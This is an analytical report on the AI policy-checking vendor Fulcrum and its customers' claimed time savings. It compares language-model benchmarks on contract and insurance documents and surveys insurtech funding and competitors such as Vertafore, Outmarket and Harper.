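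Foundation Risk Partners, a brokerage unrelated to the investor Foundation Capital, also appears on the home page. Daniel Greene, who runs property and casualty operations for its Midwest region, describes cutting tasks of 10 to 20 minutes, and sometimes an hour or two, to under three or four minutes. These figures at least measure labour time, but Greene doesn't say which tasks took two hours or how common they were, and the saving per task could range from about six minutes to almost two hours. Greene adds that the firm has sometimes rolled out 70 licences in a week. A brokerage would be unlikely to keep buying licences for a tool it found useless, so this may be better evidence of satisfaction than the reported times.

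Fulcrum reports that RCM&D now produces proposals in one hour instead of three and analyzes coverage 83% faster. The baselines seem to come from two unnamed employees, one for each task. The employee who analyzed coverage used to spend 90 to 120 minutes on a file, so 83% faster would mean 15 to 20 minutes. That time saving may not hold for the other 276 people at the firm.

### From two hours a week to fifteen

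Fulcrum's estimates of the total time saved vary. The company promises "15+ hours back in your week" on its home page, but claims more than 8 hours a week per account manager in its Microsoft listing. next play reported 6 to 8 hours or more. Tonelli told Douglas that one or two workflows save 3 to 8 hours, and that speeding up other work saves another 2 to 4 hours a week. She rounded this to a day a week, or 20%.

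The lowest figure, from the Utah brokerage Buckner, is the best documented. Fulcrum says account managers there saved more than 8.5 hours each in the first 30 days, or about two hours a week. They ran 21 workflows each in that time, saving about 24 minutes per workflow. Fulcrum reports just over 2,000 workflows in total, which suggests that the averages cover only the roughly 85% of Buckner's 110 account managers who used the software. Averaged over all 110, the saving would be closer to seven hours each.

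It isn't clear how anyone measured the 8.5 hours. Fulcrum's dashboard shows which workflows people run, so the company may have multiplied the number of runs by an assumed saving for each. The saving of two hours a week could well grow to four, because people are slow with new software in their first month and Buckner hadn't yet introduced the proposal tool, which seems to save the most time per use. Reaching fifteen would take more than practice and that tool.

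David Foster, principal at the agency Three Arbor, says on Fulcrum's *Policy checking* product page that the software saves "a full person's worth" of work at a 20-person agency, or 5% of the staff. Not everyone there will be an account manager, so the percentage saved among account managers would be higher.

The time a single task takes can fall by more than any of these averages. An unnamed account manager told Douglas that one client's complicated questions used to take an hour to answer and took 15 minutes with Fulcrum. The time saved each week depends on how often such a client writes.

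### 2,500 hours a day

The largest claim, from Fulcrum's January 2026 press release, is that its software performs more than 2,500 hours of manual work every day. That equals about 312 people working eight-hour days. Neither the release nor Araullo, who repeated the figure as hours of "servicing work", explains how the company counts the hours.

The figure of 2,500 hours a day must be an estimate of how long people would have needed, since the software finishes a check in five minutes. The most likely method is to multiply the number of tasks by an assumed time for each, so the total depends heavily on that assumption. In its Microsoft listing, Fulcrum says a manual policy check takes more than three hours. At three hours each, 833 checks a day would total about 2,500 hours, and Higginbotham's 367 a day would account for 44% of that. At the 24 minutes Buckner saved per workflow, the same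 367 checks would total about 147 hours, or 6%.

If each account manager saved 8.5 hours every 30 days, as at Buckner, Fulcrum would need about 8,800 account managers to save 2,500 hours a day, or about 6,200 if only weekdays count. Higginbotham has 1,200 users and Buckner about 94. A company with many large brokerages as customers could conceivably have several thousand users, but Fulcrum didn't give a total in the release.

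Even an accurate count of the work performed would overstate the time saved, because staff spend time reviewing the results. Some of the work is also new. Nobody had checked M3's 400 policies before, so having software check them may well have benefited clients, but it didn't save staff time or reduce the brokerage's payroll.

### Counting customers

Fulcrum's customer count rose quickly around the time of the funding announcement.

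| Date | Source | Claim | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Tonelli | 10 of the top 50 US brokerages | 10 |
| Undated, before the January 2026 announcement | next play | Nearly a third of the top 50; 25% of the top 100 | 16; 25 |
| 27 January 2026 | Fulcrum | "Many" of the top 50 | Not given |
| 27 January 2026 | Araullo, citing the company | Nearly half of the top 50 | 24 |

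If all of these are right, Fulcrum more than doubled its number of top-50 customers in under five months. A young company with satisfied references could do that, but the definition of a customer may also have changed. Fulcrum's own press release used the vaguest wording, on the same day that Araullo reported "nearly half".

A customer can be a whole firm, a region or a single office. Both of Lockton's public statements come from its West region, and they don't show whether anyone else at Lockton uses the software. Lockton would count as one of the top 50 even if no one else did. Buckner belongs to a larger group, BroadStreet Partners, and Fulcrum could count the sale under either name. A brokerage with 70 licences also adds as much to the total as one with 1,200 users. The number of paid users, or the share of each firm's policies that go through the software, would be more informative.

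### Shorter days or more accounts

Dorian Ducker, Buckner's vice president of operations, gives the most concrete account of what has changed for staff. Ducker used to see account managers in the office at 6 or 7 in the evening, and says on Fulcrum's home page that more and more of them now leave "closer to 5". This is a manager's impression, not backed by a record of hours, but Ducker could easily see when people left.

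Ducker also hopes to pay account managers more and give them time for more strategic work. Fulcrum says the software will let the same team handle more accounts. Saving two hours a week isn't enough to do all of this. If account managers spend the saved time on new clients, they won't finish work earlier.

Most of the other customers emphasize growth. Sihle has the same staff and a larger book of business, M3 kept its staffing model, and Heffernan took policy checking back from outside firms without hiring. Fulcrum's Microsoft listing says account managers can handle books 10–20% larger, but also that they can double their account coverage. Its home page claims five times their capacity. Only the 10–20% figure is close to what the reported savings could support, since someone who gains a day a week has room for about 25% more work.

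None of the featured brokerages reports dismissing account managers. They outsource less, so any job losses would first affect the outside firms. The effect on hiring is harder to see, because a brokerage that grows by 20% "without additional headcount" has not hired people it would otherwise have needed, and those people don't appear in a case study.

Taking work back from a vendor can also add to an account manager's duties. Heffernan's account managers now review discrepancies that a vendor used to find and report, although Fulcrum says there is "no change" to what the managers do. Sebastiani likes the arrangement and told Insurance Journal she can now concentrate on the client relationship instead of being "tangled in all the to-dos". Colleagues with heavier workloads may feel differently, but nobody has published a survey of them.

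### Users who don't speak through Fulcrum

Web searches found no independent accounts from Fulcrum users, favourable or critical. The searches didn't cover review sites or forums, where account managers would be most likely to complain, so the absence of criticism is little evidence that users are satisfied.

The best independent reporting is about similar software. *Making Dollars and Sense of AI* (Tobenkin, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Leader's Edge, reports what executives at brokerages and their suppliers said AI had done for their back offices. ReSource Pro, which provides services to brokerages, had seen human hours fall by 20–30% in policy checking, certificates and loss runs. The brokerage IMA had begun to cut the time for comparing policies and quotes by a third. These savings are much smaller than a cut from three hours to a few minutes.

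Chris Watkins, ReSource Pro's chief information officer, thought most AI projects had "negative to questionable ROI". ReSource Pro employs thousands of people, so it has a reason to doubt that software can replace them. Its processes may also have been efficient already, leaving less to save. IMA doesn't have the same reason for doubt, but its result is similar. However, Michael DeGusta of the insurance distributor Amwins reported large savings from replacing outsourced work with AI that Amwins runs itself. This supports Fulcrum's basic argument, though not its numbers.

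Many of the people Tobenkin interviewed said precise measurements were hard to get. Holmes Murphy, which invested in Fulcrum through BrokerTech Ventures, was still working out the business case for AI in early 2026. Its chief information officer, Dave Ashton, expected to deploy AI for policy checking later that year. He was considering building it in-house because, he said, products from startups don't always integrate as well with a brokerage's other systems. Ashton didn't mention Fulcrum, but Holmes Murphy had apparently not yet chosen Fulcrum's main product.

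## Tests of language models on insurance documents

Web searches found no independent test of Fulcrum's accuracy, but researchers have tested language models on related work, such as finding mistakes in long contracts and applying a carrier's rules to applications. Fulcrum's product adds its own retrieval and validation stages, so it could do better or worse than a model alone.

### Two tools with the same accuracy

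Suppose a brokerage receives 10,000 policies a year and 2,000 of them (20%) contain a discrepancy, slightly below the 23% that Higginbotham's carriers had to change. A tool that finds 95% of the faulty policies misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 8,000 sound policies, it sends 400 of them to an account manager.

The tool is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 policies, so its maker can truthfully call it 95% accurate. A tool that never raises a false alarm but finds only three-quarters of the faulty policies would also be 95% accurate on the same policies.

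| Invented tool | Faulty policies found | Faulty policies missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 95%, with some false alarms | 1,900 | 100 | 400 | 95% |
| Finds 75%, with no false alarms | 1,500 | 500 | 0 | 95% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 80% |

Most brokerages would choose the tool with 400 false alarms, because each takes only a few minutes to clear and a missed discrepancy can cost far more.

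Researchers therefore usually report both recall, the share of real errors that a tool finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The tool with the false alarms has a recall of 95%. Its precision is 83%, because 1,900 of its 2,300 flags are correct.

The result also depends on whether the vendor counts correct fields or fully correct documents. FurtherAI's *Underwriting Summary Accuracy* gives the example of a schedule of values (a list of insured properties) that covers 500 locations and can hold about 30,000 fields. FurtherAI reports over 95% accuracy per field on such schedules, which could still leave well over a thousand wrong values in that one. If software extracts 200 fields from each insurance policy, gets each field right 99.9% of the time and makes its mistakes independently, about 18% of policies will contain at least one wrong value.

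Even if the tool does well in tests, a brokerage needs to compare it with the outsourcing firm it would replace before deciding whether to buy it. If there are 2,000 faulty policies, a tool that finds 95% of them misses 100, which is fewer than the 400 missed by a firm that finds 80% but more than the 40 missed by a firm that finds 98%.

### Mistakes in long contracts

The test most like a policy check is *ContractScrub*, a legal benchmark. Lawyers "scrub" a contract before signing by checking the final text for errors and inconsistencies. For the benchmark, experienced lawyers wrote contracts containing misused defined terms, incorrect references and inconsistent language. Nine lawyers produced its 3,014 items in 44 contracts, according to *Thomson* (2026), a paper about a language model of the same name for legal and other professional work.

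In the original test, only one model had an average recall above 60%. *Thomson* has scores for newer models: 65.4 for GPT 5.4, 61.7 for Claude Opus 4.8, 59.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 51.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. If these scores also measure recall, the best of these newer models missed about a third of the errors.

Fulcrum's software has an advantage over these models because it can compare the policy with a quote or a record. A model given only one contract must detect errors without information about what the parties agreed. Specialized training may also help. The largest Thomson model scored 56.3, up from 40.9 for the general model its developers started with, but still below the best general models.

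In *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues used AI to plant discrepancies in real contracts, making more than 7,500 altered versions. In the simplest task, a model received the original and the altered contract and answered yes or no to whether there was a discrepancy. Checking a policy against a quote is harder in one respect, because the quote is not an earlier draft of the policy and the two documents differ in many harmless ways.

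On commercial contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of about 92%, close to the invented tool's 95%, but its precision and accuracy were both only about 48%. These figures imply that it flagged nearly every contract, including roughly 95% of the unaltered ones. At that rate, 7,600 of the brokerage's 8,000 sound policies would go to an account manager. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, since real contracts contain mistakes that nobody planted. The four models tested were also small or old by late 2026 standards, so newer ones may do much better.

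Missing text is harder to find than changed text. The evidence on this comes from medicine, not insurance. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models on clinical notes with planted omissions. One of the best setups found 24.6% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and another found 36.9% with a rate of 6.2%. In an earlier study, physicians who reviewed notes without the source document caught about a quarter to a third. Policy checkers should do better when the quote lists every form the policy ought to include.

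A model can also overlook text that is there. In *ContractEval* (2025), a test on commercial contracts, models wrongly reported that a contract had no relevant clause in about 1% to more than 30% of cases, depending on the model. This mistake would hurt Dunmore Roofing, the invented client, if a model missed the endorsement in its policy limiting cover to residential roofs.

### Carriers' rules and life insurance policies

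Tests that use insurance material mostly concern underwriting, in which a carrier decides whether to insure a business and on what terms. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 300 tasks at a fictional carrier. Qualified underwriters helped design the carrier's rules and rejected unrealistic tasks. The models had to search a database, consult the guidelines and question a simulated underwriter, who gave at most two facts at a time. They then decided, for example, whether the carrier would want to insure the business or what deductible to offer.

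Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 88% or 90% of answers correct (the paper contains both figures), and the weakest models got 30%. Dsouza and colleagues also ran the tasks up to four times with two of the best models. When they counted only the tasks that a model got right every time, the success rate fell by roughly 20%. A brokerage that checked the same policy twice could therefore get different results.

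The models typically erred by relying on general knowledge of insurance. When GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano recommended products, 58–66% of the time they suggested ones that the fictional carrier didn't sell but that are common in the real industry. Accuracy also fell when the right answer was surprising. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from nearly 100% on the least surprising tasks to 66% on the most surprising ones, while Sonnet 4.5 dropped only from 92% to 88%. This matters in policy checking because the term that leaves a client uninsured is often an unusual one.

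*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to Fulcrum's general design. The study tested a single model, a model with retrieval, and a group of three agents on 635 invented small-business applications, using an invented 143-page rulebook. The agents looked up missing facts and checked any reasoning that took several steps. In one example, a shop leases 12,000 square feet and uses half of it for groceries, but the rules allow less than 5,000 square feet of grocery space. The system has to calculate that groceries take up 6,000 square feet before it can apply the rule. The agents did best overall, and their lead was largest on cases like this and on those with missing information. Connecting Dunmore's endorsement with its warehouse work takes similar reasoning.

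Neither underwriting test involves comparing two documents, and Dsouza and colleagues had no human baseline. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) uses material closer to a brokerage's. The models read life insurance contracts and decided whether each one covered a given event. Their most common error was answering "denied" when the right answer was "not applicable". For instance, one question concerned a loan against a policy's cash value, but one of the contracts had no clause about loans. In a brokerage's coverage comparison, this error could lead a model to list an exclusion that isn't in the policy.

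The newest models do very well on Coverage Cat's *AI benchmark*, which has 48 insurance tasks. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and several others passed all 48, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 33 and Kimi K3 passed 25. These gaps suggest that the choice of model still matters a great deal. But AI wrote both the scenarios and the answer keys, and no independent insurance expert has reviewed them. A perfect score also doesn't rule out errors, since a model that fails one task in 20 on average would still have about a 9% chance of passing all 48.

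### Lawyers and software on the same contracts

The best comparison with humans comes from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. In *Contract Intelligence* (de la Roche, 2025), Harvey gave its software and a group of hired lawyers the same contracts, with 22 to 37 questions for each contract type. Harvey's own specialists settled disagreements between the software and the lawyers, and reviewed a sample of the answers they agreed on in case both were wrong.

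The lawyers and the software scored similarly overall but made different mistakes. The software made assumptions about documents that the contract mentioned but Harvey hadn't supplied. It could also be too literal, answering that a lease required both consent and notice when the lawyers correctly answered that it required consent. The lawyers made one-off slips, such as swapping the buyer and the seller or missing a key phrase. Lawyers working with the software scored at least 5% higher than either did alone.

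This result favors the way Fulcrum's customers say they work, with software listing discrepancies and a person reviewing them. However, Harvey was testing its own product, and its lawyers knew what to look for because they were answering set questions. An account manager who sees only a list of discrepancies doesn't have those questions as a guide.

### What was possible before 2026

Anand, Fulcrum's chief technology officer, said in the January 2026 press release that solving the brokerages' problem "simply wasn't possible before now", and he credited recent developments in AI for the change. He must have meant that software couldn't solve it before, since people had been checking policies by hand for decades.

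The timing is roughly right if "now" includes the past couple of years. De la Roche says that in 2024 Harvey's specialized agents were already close to perfect on the most valuable contract terms, while unmodified models found only about 65–70% of the terms they should have. Fulcrum was selling proposal software to Heffernan that year.

Models have improved quickly since then. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name had reached 41.3% by November 2026, while the other models in its table scored between about 18% and 21%. Most of this progress came after Anand's statement, so the models Fulcrum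 had in January were much weaker than the ones it can use now.

Cost has fallen too. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a policy check that cost $5 in computing in January 2025 would have cost about 38 cents a year later. The rate varies by task, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two mathematics tests. Lower prices make it practical to check each policy several times and have a person review any disagreements, although repeated checks won't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

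Anand's claim is therefore reasonable if it refers to software that produces a useful first list for a person to review. The published tests don't show that software in January 2026 could safely replace that review. The contract-scrubbing scores don't include GPT-6 and Fable 5.2, which may have narrowed the gap. But ContractScrub found that models can do well on general tests and still miss errors in contracts.

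### A trial with an answer key

A brokerage could settle most of this by having different checkers review the same policies. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) describes a small test of this kind, which compared models' and lawyers' reviews of ten procurement contracts with an agreed answer key. Senior lawyers also recorded their time. Ten contracts are enough to compare speed, but far too few to measure how often a checker misses a rare error.

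Suppose the trial used 400 recent policies, each with its quote and the brokerage's record, and half of them contained a discrepancy. Real errors are less common than that, so the organizers would have to select faulty policies or plant some errors, including missing endorsements and changed wording as well as wrong numbers. Two experts would check every policy separately, and a third would settle their disagreements and mark which discrepancies could affect a claim. At three hours per policy, Fulcrum's figure for a manual check, the first two experts would need 2,400 hours in total, or just over a working year for one person.

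The agent, an outsourcing firm and a group of account managers would then each check all 400 without seeing the key or one another's results. A second group would review the agent's list, as account managers do at Heffernan, to show whether they catch what it missed. Ideally the policies would arrive mixed in with ordinary work, because people check more carefully when they know they are being tested. The test would require documents that Fulcrum had not used to adjust its software.

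The outsourcing firm would have to disclose how it works, because beating its cheapest service would prove less than beating its most careful one. ReSource Pro's *AI Meets Accuracy* (2025) announced a range of policy checks that combine AI with expert review in different proportions, including a self-service AI option.

If a checker reported something that wasn't in the key, the experts would decide whether it was a real discrepancy without knowing who had found it. The organizers would publish each group's missed discrepancies, false alarms, staff time and turnaround. With 200 faulty policies, a recall of 95% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 80% but not from 93%. The margin would be wider for the most serious errors because there would be fewer of them, so a brokerage that cared mainly about those would need to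 include more of them in the sample.

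## Investment in the sector and competing products

When Fulcrum announced its $25 million round, AI companies were already getting most of the investment in insurance technology firms, or insurtechs. For context, Araullo cited figures from the third quarter of 2025, when AI-centered insurtechs raised $751.72 million in 49 deals, 74.8% of the sector's total. By mid-2026 their share was close to 100%. By October, at least three companies selling similar software had raised more than Fulcrum.

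### Four quarters of funding

The figures come from the quarterly reports of Gallagher Re, the reinsurance arm of Arthur J. Gallagher, one of the largest US brokers. *Gallagher Re Analyzes How AI Is Transforming Commercial Insurance*, an article on Captive.com, attributes the $751.72 million to that quarter's report. It also reports 76 deals across the whole sector, the fewest since the second quarter of 2020. AI companies therefore took a large share of an unusually small number of deals.

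| Quarter | All insurtech funding | AI-focused companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.01 billion | $752 million | 74.8% |
| Q4 2025 | About $1.68 billion | $1.31 billion | 77.9% |
| Q1 2026 | $1.63 billion | About $1.55 billion | 95% |
| Q2 2026 | $2.44 billion | $2.42 billion | 99.1% |

The fourth-quarter figures for AI companies are from Insurance Journal's *Global Insurtech Funding Surges on Record Re/Insurance Investments* (2026), and the total is calculated from the share. The first-quarter figures are from Gallagher Re's *Global InsurTech Report for Q1 2026* (2026), and the second-quarter figures are from Wells's *InsurTech funding hits four-year high as AI firms capture 99% of investment* (2026). Newer totals probably exist, because Rosanes's *AI is closing the data gap in credit and trade finance underwriting* (2026) covered Gallagher Re's third-quarter report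 in early November.

AI companies' share of insurtech investment rose from 74.8% to 99.1%. Some of that rise may be relabeling, since any startup seeking investment has a reason to call itself an AI company. It is hard to infer investors' preferences from the 99.1% share because almost no other companies are left to compare. Andrew Johnston, Gallagher Re's global head of insurtech, expects AI and insurtech to become practically synonymous.

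The growth was also uneven. Rounds of $100 million or more brought in $1.67 billion of the second quarter's $2.44 billion. The remaining deals totaled about $770 million, an average of roughly $8 million each. Early-stage funding fell 51.8% from the previous quarter, when a single round of more than $100 million had contributed to a surge.

FT Partners, an investment bank, put second-quarter funding at about $1.5 billion, 7% below the first quarter, while Gallagher Re's total rose by half. Araullo's figure of around $7 billion a year is also hard to reconcile with Gallagher Re's $5.08 billion for 2025. These totals show that money was available, but they are too inconsistent to show how fast the sector was growing.

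Fulcrum's round was ordinary by these standards. The average AI-centered deal in the last quarter of 2025 was $22.14 million, and Fulcrum's Series A was probably smaller than that, because the $25 million includes seed money from 2023. *Insurance Distribution* (Klauber, Hirsch and Bass, 2026), a research report from the investment bank William Blair, lists the whole $25 million as a Series A. It does the same with FurtherAI's $30 million and Harper's $47 million, which are also totals, so it overstates the size of all three rounds.

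### Selling software or owning the brokerage

Fulcrum's competitors fall into two camps. Some sell software to existing insurance firms, and others use AI to run brokerages themselves.

| Company | Business | Latest known round | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulcrum | Software for brokerages | Series A, January 2026 | $25 million |
| Outmarket | Software for brokerages | $34.5 million, by October 2026 | $56.5 million |
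| FurtherAI | Software for carriers and brokerages | $25 million, October 2025 | $30 million |
| Pace | Software for carriers and brokerages | $46 million, May 2026 | At least $56 million |
| Harper | New commercial brokerage | Series A, February 2026 | $47 million |
| AGI | Buys existing agencies | Almost $70 million, July 2026 | Almost $70 million |
| Corridor | New brokerage for health benefits | $25 million, September 2026 | At least $25 million |

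Outmarket is the closest match to Fulcrum. Its chief executive, Vishal Sankhla, told Axios about a $17 million Series A in May 2026, and by October it had raised a further $34.5 million, according to Claims Journal's *Outmarket in California AI Raises $34.5M Series B* (2026). Like Fulcrum, it connects to brokerages' existing agency-management systems. It reports more than 300 agency customers and 10,000 active users, or about 33 users per agency. Fulcrum has 1,200 users at Higginbotham alone, so the two companies may not often compete for the same customers yet. Outmarket also covers personal insurance and employee benefits, which gives it more to sell to small agencies that handle many types of insurance.

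FurtherAI and Pace also sell to carriers. FurtherAI's software handles new applications, policy comparison, claims and compliance, and the company planned to spend its Series A on more workflows, deeper integration and sales, according to PYMNTS's *FurtherAI Raises $25 Million for AI Workspace for Insurance*. The argument for this breadth is that all these tasks start with extracting facts from messy documents, so a company that does this well for a carrier can sell much the same product to a broker. The argument for Fulcrum's narrower product is that everyone can extract the facts, but a generalist might skip the work of fitting them into a brokerage's own templates and records.

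Pace announced its $10 million Series A on the same day as Fulcrum's round and raised $46 million more within four months. Pace's chief executive, Jamie Cuffe, argues in *Pace raises $10 million from Sequoia as enterprise AI collides with insurance* (Garfinkle, 2026) that insurance suits agents because of its volume. Some insurers process millions of applications, he says, and a tool that only helps a person with each one doesn't solve the volume problem.

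Harper is a brokerage for small businesses, not a seller of software to brokers. Klauber and colleagues describe its pitch as faster service at greater scale than established firms can offer. Fenwick, the law firm that represented Harper's lead investor, says the funding will go toward staff, relationships with carriers and AI infrastructure. Corridor is trying something similar in health benefits for small businesses. Its $25 million in funding came days after a $600 million investment aimed at the same clients, according to Bolivar (2026) in *Investors pour capital into AI-native small business health plans*.

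American Growth Insurance (AGI) buys insurance agencies instead of starting one. In *AGI raises $70M to buy up and transform insurance firms*, Wheatley (2026) reports the company's claim that as many as 40% of US insurance agents are within ten years of retirement and that the industry is struggling to replace them. AGI therefore wants to keep people for talking to clients and automate the rest of the work. Its chief executive, Brian Morgan, argues that agencies are better off selling to AGI than attempting the automation themselves. Investors have committed the $70 million, but AGI may not have received all of it.

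Klauber and colleagues estimate that the largest brokers spend about 30% of revenue on their middle office, which includes account managers, and that AI will make it 10–15% more efficient over 5 to 10 years. If the same held for a hypothetical brokerage with $10 million in revenue, it would save $300,000 to $450,000 a year. A software company that charged a fifth of the saving, in line with the 5:1 return at Lockton's West region, would earn $60,000 to $90,000 a year. A company that bought the brokerage would keep the full saving, but AGI's funding would cover only two such purchases at $30 million each without borrowing.

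A new brokerage like Harper avoids that cost but has to win its clients one at a time. Commercial brokers keep more than 90% of their clients each year, so few clients are looking for a new broker. Klauber and colleagues think companies that sell to brokers have better prospects in the near term. They point out that three earlier startups that tried to displace established firms, Newfront, Next Insurance and Vouch, were all sold to larger companies for less than their peak valuations. William Blair does business with companies it covers, perhaps including some that the startups want to displace, but that doesn't change the fact of the three sales.

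### Why Fulcrum's investors expect a large market

Foundation Capital justifies its investment in Fulcrum by a "$4.6T services-as-software opportunity" rather than by what brokerages now spend on software. Services-as-software means software that does work companies currently pay employees or outside contractors to do, and the $4.6 trillion covers far more than insurance. The argument for Fulcrum is that a brokerage with a modest software budget may have a large budget for policy checking, and a product that does the checking can take money from it.

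Reid Christian, a general partner at CRV, says in Fulcrum's press release that brokers are at the center of a trillion-dollar market but their systems are decades old. Replacing a database that holds every client record is slow and risky. If Fulcrum works on top of it, the brokerage can cancel an outsourcing contract without replacing the database. According to the release, many of Fulcrum's large customers used to depend on offshore firms for policy checks and can now spend what they paid those firms on clients and growth.

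Cuffe estimates that companies spend around $70 billion a year on outsourced insurance work, and Bryan Schreier of Sequoia, which invested in Pace, describes a $100 billion market. Both figures include work for carriers, which Fulcrum doesn't sell to. They also measure what companies now pay people to do the work, and software companies may not be able to charge nearly as much.

Suppose a brokerage pays an outsourcing firm $15 per check for 20,000 policies a year, or $300,000 (all prices here are invented). Fulcrum could charge $10 and take in $200,000, saving the brokerage a third. But if a competitor then offered a similar check for $4, the same work would bring in only $80,000. The brokerage would get most of the benefit, and the market would shrink by almost three-quarters with the same number of policies checked. Investors in Fulcrum are therefore betting both that it can do the work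 and that customers will have a reason not to switch to a cheaper competitor. Foundation's "context graph", the accumulated record of how each brokerage makes decisions, would be such a reason if Fulcrum finishes building it.

### The database owners' own agents

The companies that own the agency-management systems may be best placed to compete with Fulcrum. They already have the client records and a contract with the brokerage, and they can correct a coverage limit in those records without anyone else's permission.

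Applied Systems, which makes Epic, has an AI platform called Epic Conductor. *Applied puts numbers on AI platform for independent agencies* (Recamara, 2026) reported in September that agencies were adopting AI quickly but mostly for marketing, and that Applied was promising much deeper automation. Applied is an awkward competitor for Fulcrum because Heffernan and other Fulcrum customers keep their records in Epic. Applied is also in litigation with Comulate, a startup that sells accounting software to brokers.

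Vertafore, another owner of agency-management systems, went further in October 2026 and released two agents to all its customers. One copies data from policy documents into the management system. The other checks whether the issued policy matches the coverage the agency requested, as Fulcrum's main product does. Staff review and approve the updates, and the system keeps an audit record, according to Beinsure's *Vertafore launches AI agents to automate insurance policy verification and management* (2026).

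Vertafore says its checking agent cuts verification time by "up to 90%" per line of business. A policy can contain several lines of business, or types of cover, such as property and general liability. The 90% figure is a maximum from early testing. It doesn't measure how many discrepancies the agent found, so it can't show whether Vertafore's checks are better or worse than Fulcrum's. The separate figure of up to 87% is for the data-entry agent, on packages of commercial property and general liability insurance.

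James Thom, Vertafore's president and chief AI officer, says some of the policy information agencies depend on does not reach the management system, and that Vertafore's AI agents strengthen it as a "true system of record". Fulcrum tells brokerages to keep the management system for storage and do the work elsewhere, while Vertafore wants them to do both in one place, which is simpler for an agency that uses only Vertafore's products.

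Fulcrum still has some advantages. It announced policy checking 13 months before Vertafore's agent became generally available, and it has large customers who will recommend it. Brokerages that grow by acquisition often end up with several management systems. Gallagher, for instance, bought AssuredPartners in 2025 and expects to need until mid-2027 to move all of that company's branches onto one system. A product that works the same way across systems would be useful in the meantime, provided Fulcrum can connect to all of them. Database owners have less reason than Fulcrum to make their agents work well with a competitor's database.

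The head start may not last, because policy checking is no longer unusual. At a trade conference in October 2026, executives of Sapiens and Sixfold, which sell software to insurers, predicted a funding squeeze and failures among AI vendors, according to Insurance Business' *Insurtech AI shakeout looms as start-ups crowd the market* (2026). They have an interest in telling customers that smaller vendors are risky. In August, Johnston of Gallagher Re saw no shortage of capital but found that insurtechs were burning through more cash than ever. If Fulcrum's 40 or so employees each cost $250,000 a year, which is a guess, the total is $10 million a year, and a Series A of around $19 million would last less than two years without revenue. Fulcrum does have revenue but hasn't disclosed how much.

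### Large brokers with tools of their own

The biggest brokerages can also build their own software or adapt a general AI model. Klauber and colleagues collected these brokerages' announcements. Aon says a policy check now takes 30 minutes instead of 48 hours, and a certificate takes under five minutes instead of several hours. Most of the time saved on policy checks must be waiting time, as in Fulcrum's case studies.

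Gallagher's numbers are smaller and look more like time spent working. Summarizing loss runs takes 100 minutes, down from 150, and entering data in the management system takes 45, down from 60. HUB International, which introduced Anthropic's Claude in late 2025, reports saving 2.5 hours per employee per week, slightly more than the roughly two hours Buckner's account managers saved in their first month with Fulcrum. The comparison is rough because HUB's figure may cover different jobs and nobody has said how either firm measured the time. But Fulcrum has a problem if a general assistant can save about as much time as a specialized product.

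Some of these brokers may use purchased software for part of this work, and a few could be Fulcrum customers. The announcements mostly leave out who made the tools. Smaller brokerages have less money for engineers, so a firm the size of Heffernan is more likely than Aon to buy software.

Klauber and colleagues expect cost savings to be smaller than the time savings that managers advertise, because AI costs money to run and brokerages need junior staff to train as future producers. They therefore predict slower hiring, with few outright job cuts. By contrast, Acrisure, a large private brokerage, has announced plans to reduce its headcount by about 11% through the end of 2027, citing AI and other technology.

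### Outsourcing firms and offshore staff

Outsourcing firms can offer AI software themselves before they lose contracts to software competitors. ReSource Pro already includes a self-service AI option in its range of policy checks. Selling that option may reduce its revenue from labor, but ReSource Pro would lose more revenue if the customer switched to Fulcrum.

Outsourcing firms could be stronger competitors than Fulcrum's comparisons suggest. Fulcrum compares its software with a slow manual check, but in 2026 the alternative may be an outsourcing firm with similar software and cheaper reviewers. Both options require someone to review the list of discrepancies. At Heffernan, an account manager in the United States now does this. The account manager's time presumably costs more than an offshore checker's, but the account manager knows the client better.

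Some brokers have their own offshore staff. Gallagher employs 18,300 people in lower-cost service centers, about a quarter of its workforce, up from 2,700 in 2016. Replacing their work with software would mean shrinking an operation that Gallagher spent a decade building. The total covers many kinds of work, so it doesn't show how AI has affected the number of offshore policy checkers.

### The February fall in broker shares

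Two weeks after Fulcrum's announcement, investors in the large public brokers became alarmed about AI. On 9 February 2026, Insurify, an online insurance agent, announced an app that lets people compare car insurance inside ChatGPT. The S&P 500's index of insurance brokers fell 10.7% that week, while the S&P 500 fell 1.5%, as Ross (2026) reported for S&P Global. Gallagher fell 17.9%, Aon 10.1% and Brown & Brown only 3.6%.

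Cindy Chen, an analyst at CreditSights, told Ross that the app was aimed at ordinary car insurance buyers, while the large brokers mostly serve businesses with complicated risks. She attributed the fall to worry about what AI might do later, and thought it was overdone. Insurify's own co-chief executive, Giorgos Zacharia, called it a possible "overreaction".

Sequoia argued in a 2026 blog post that clients would stop using brokers, and ranked insurance brokerage among the best targets for AI because brokers mostly compare carriers and fill in forms. (Sequoia also backs Pace, which sells to brokers.) Klauber and colleagues answer that a company's risk manager sees one renewal a year, whereas a large broker sees hundreds and knows which carriers are lowering their prices. A carrier that sells directly can offer only its own policies, and it won't help a client contest a claim it has denied.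 These arguments are stronger for a manufacturer with six kinds of insurance than for a bakery with one simple policy, and Harper is looking for clients roughly like the bakery.

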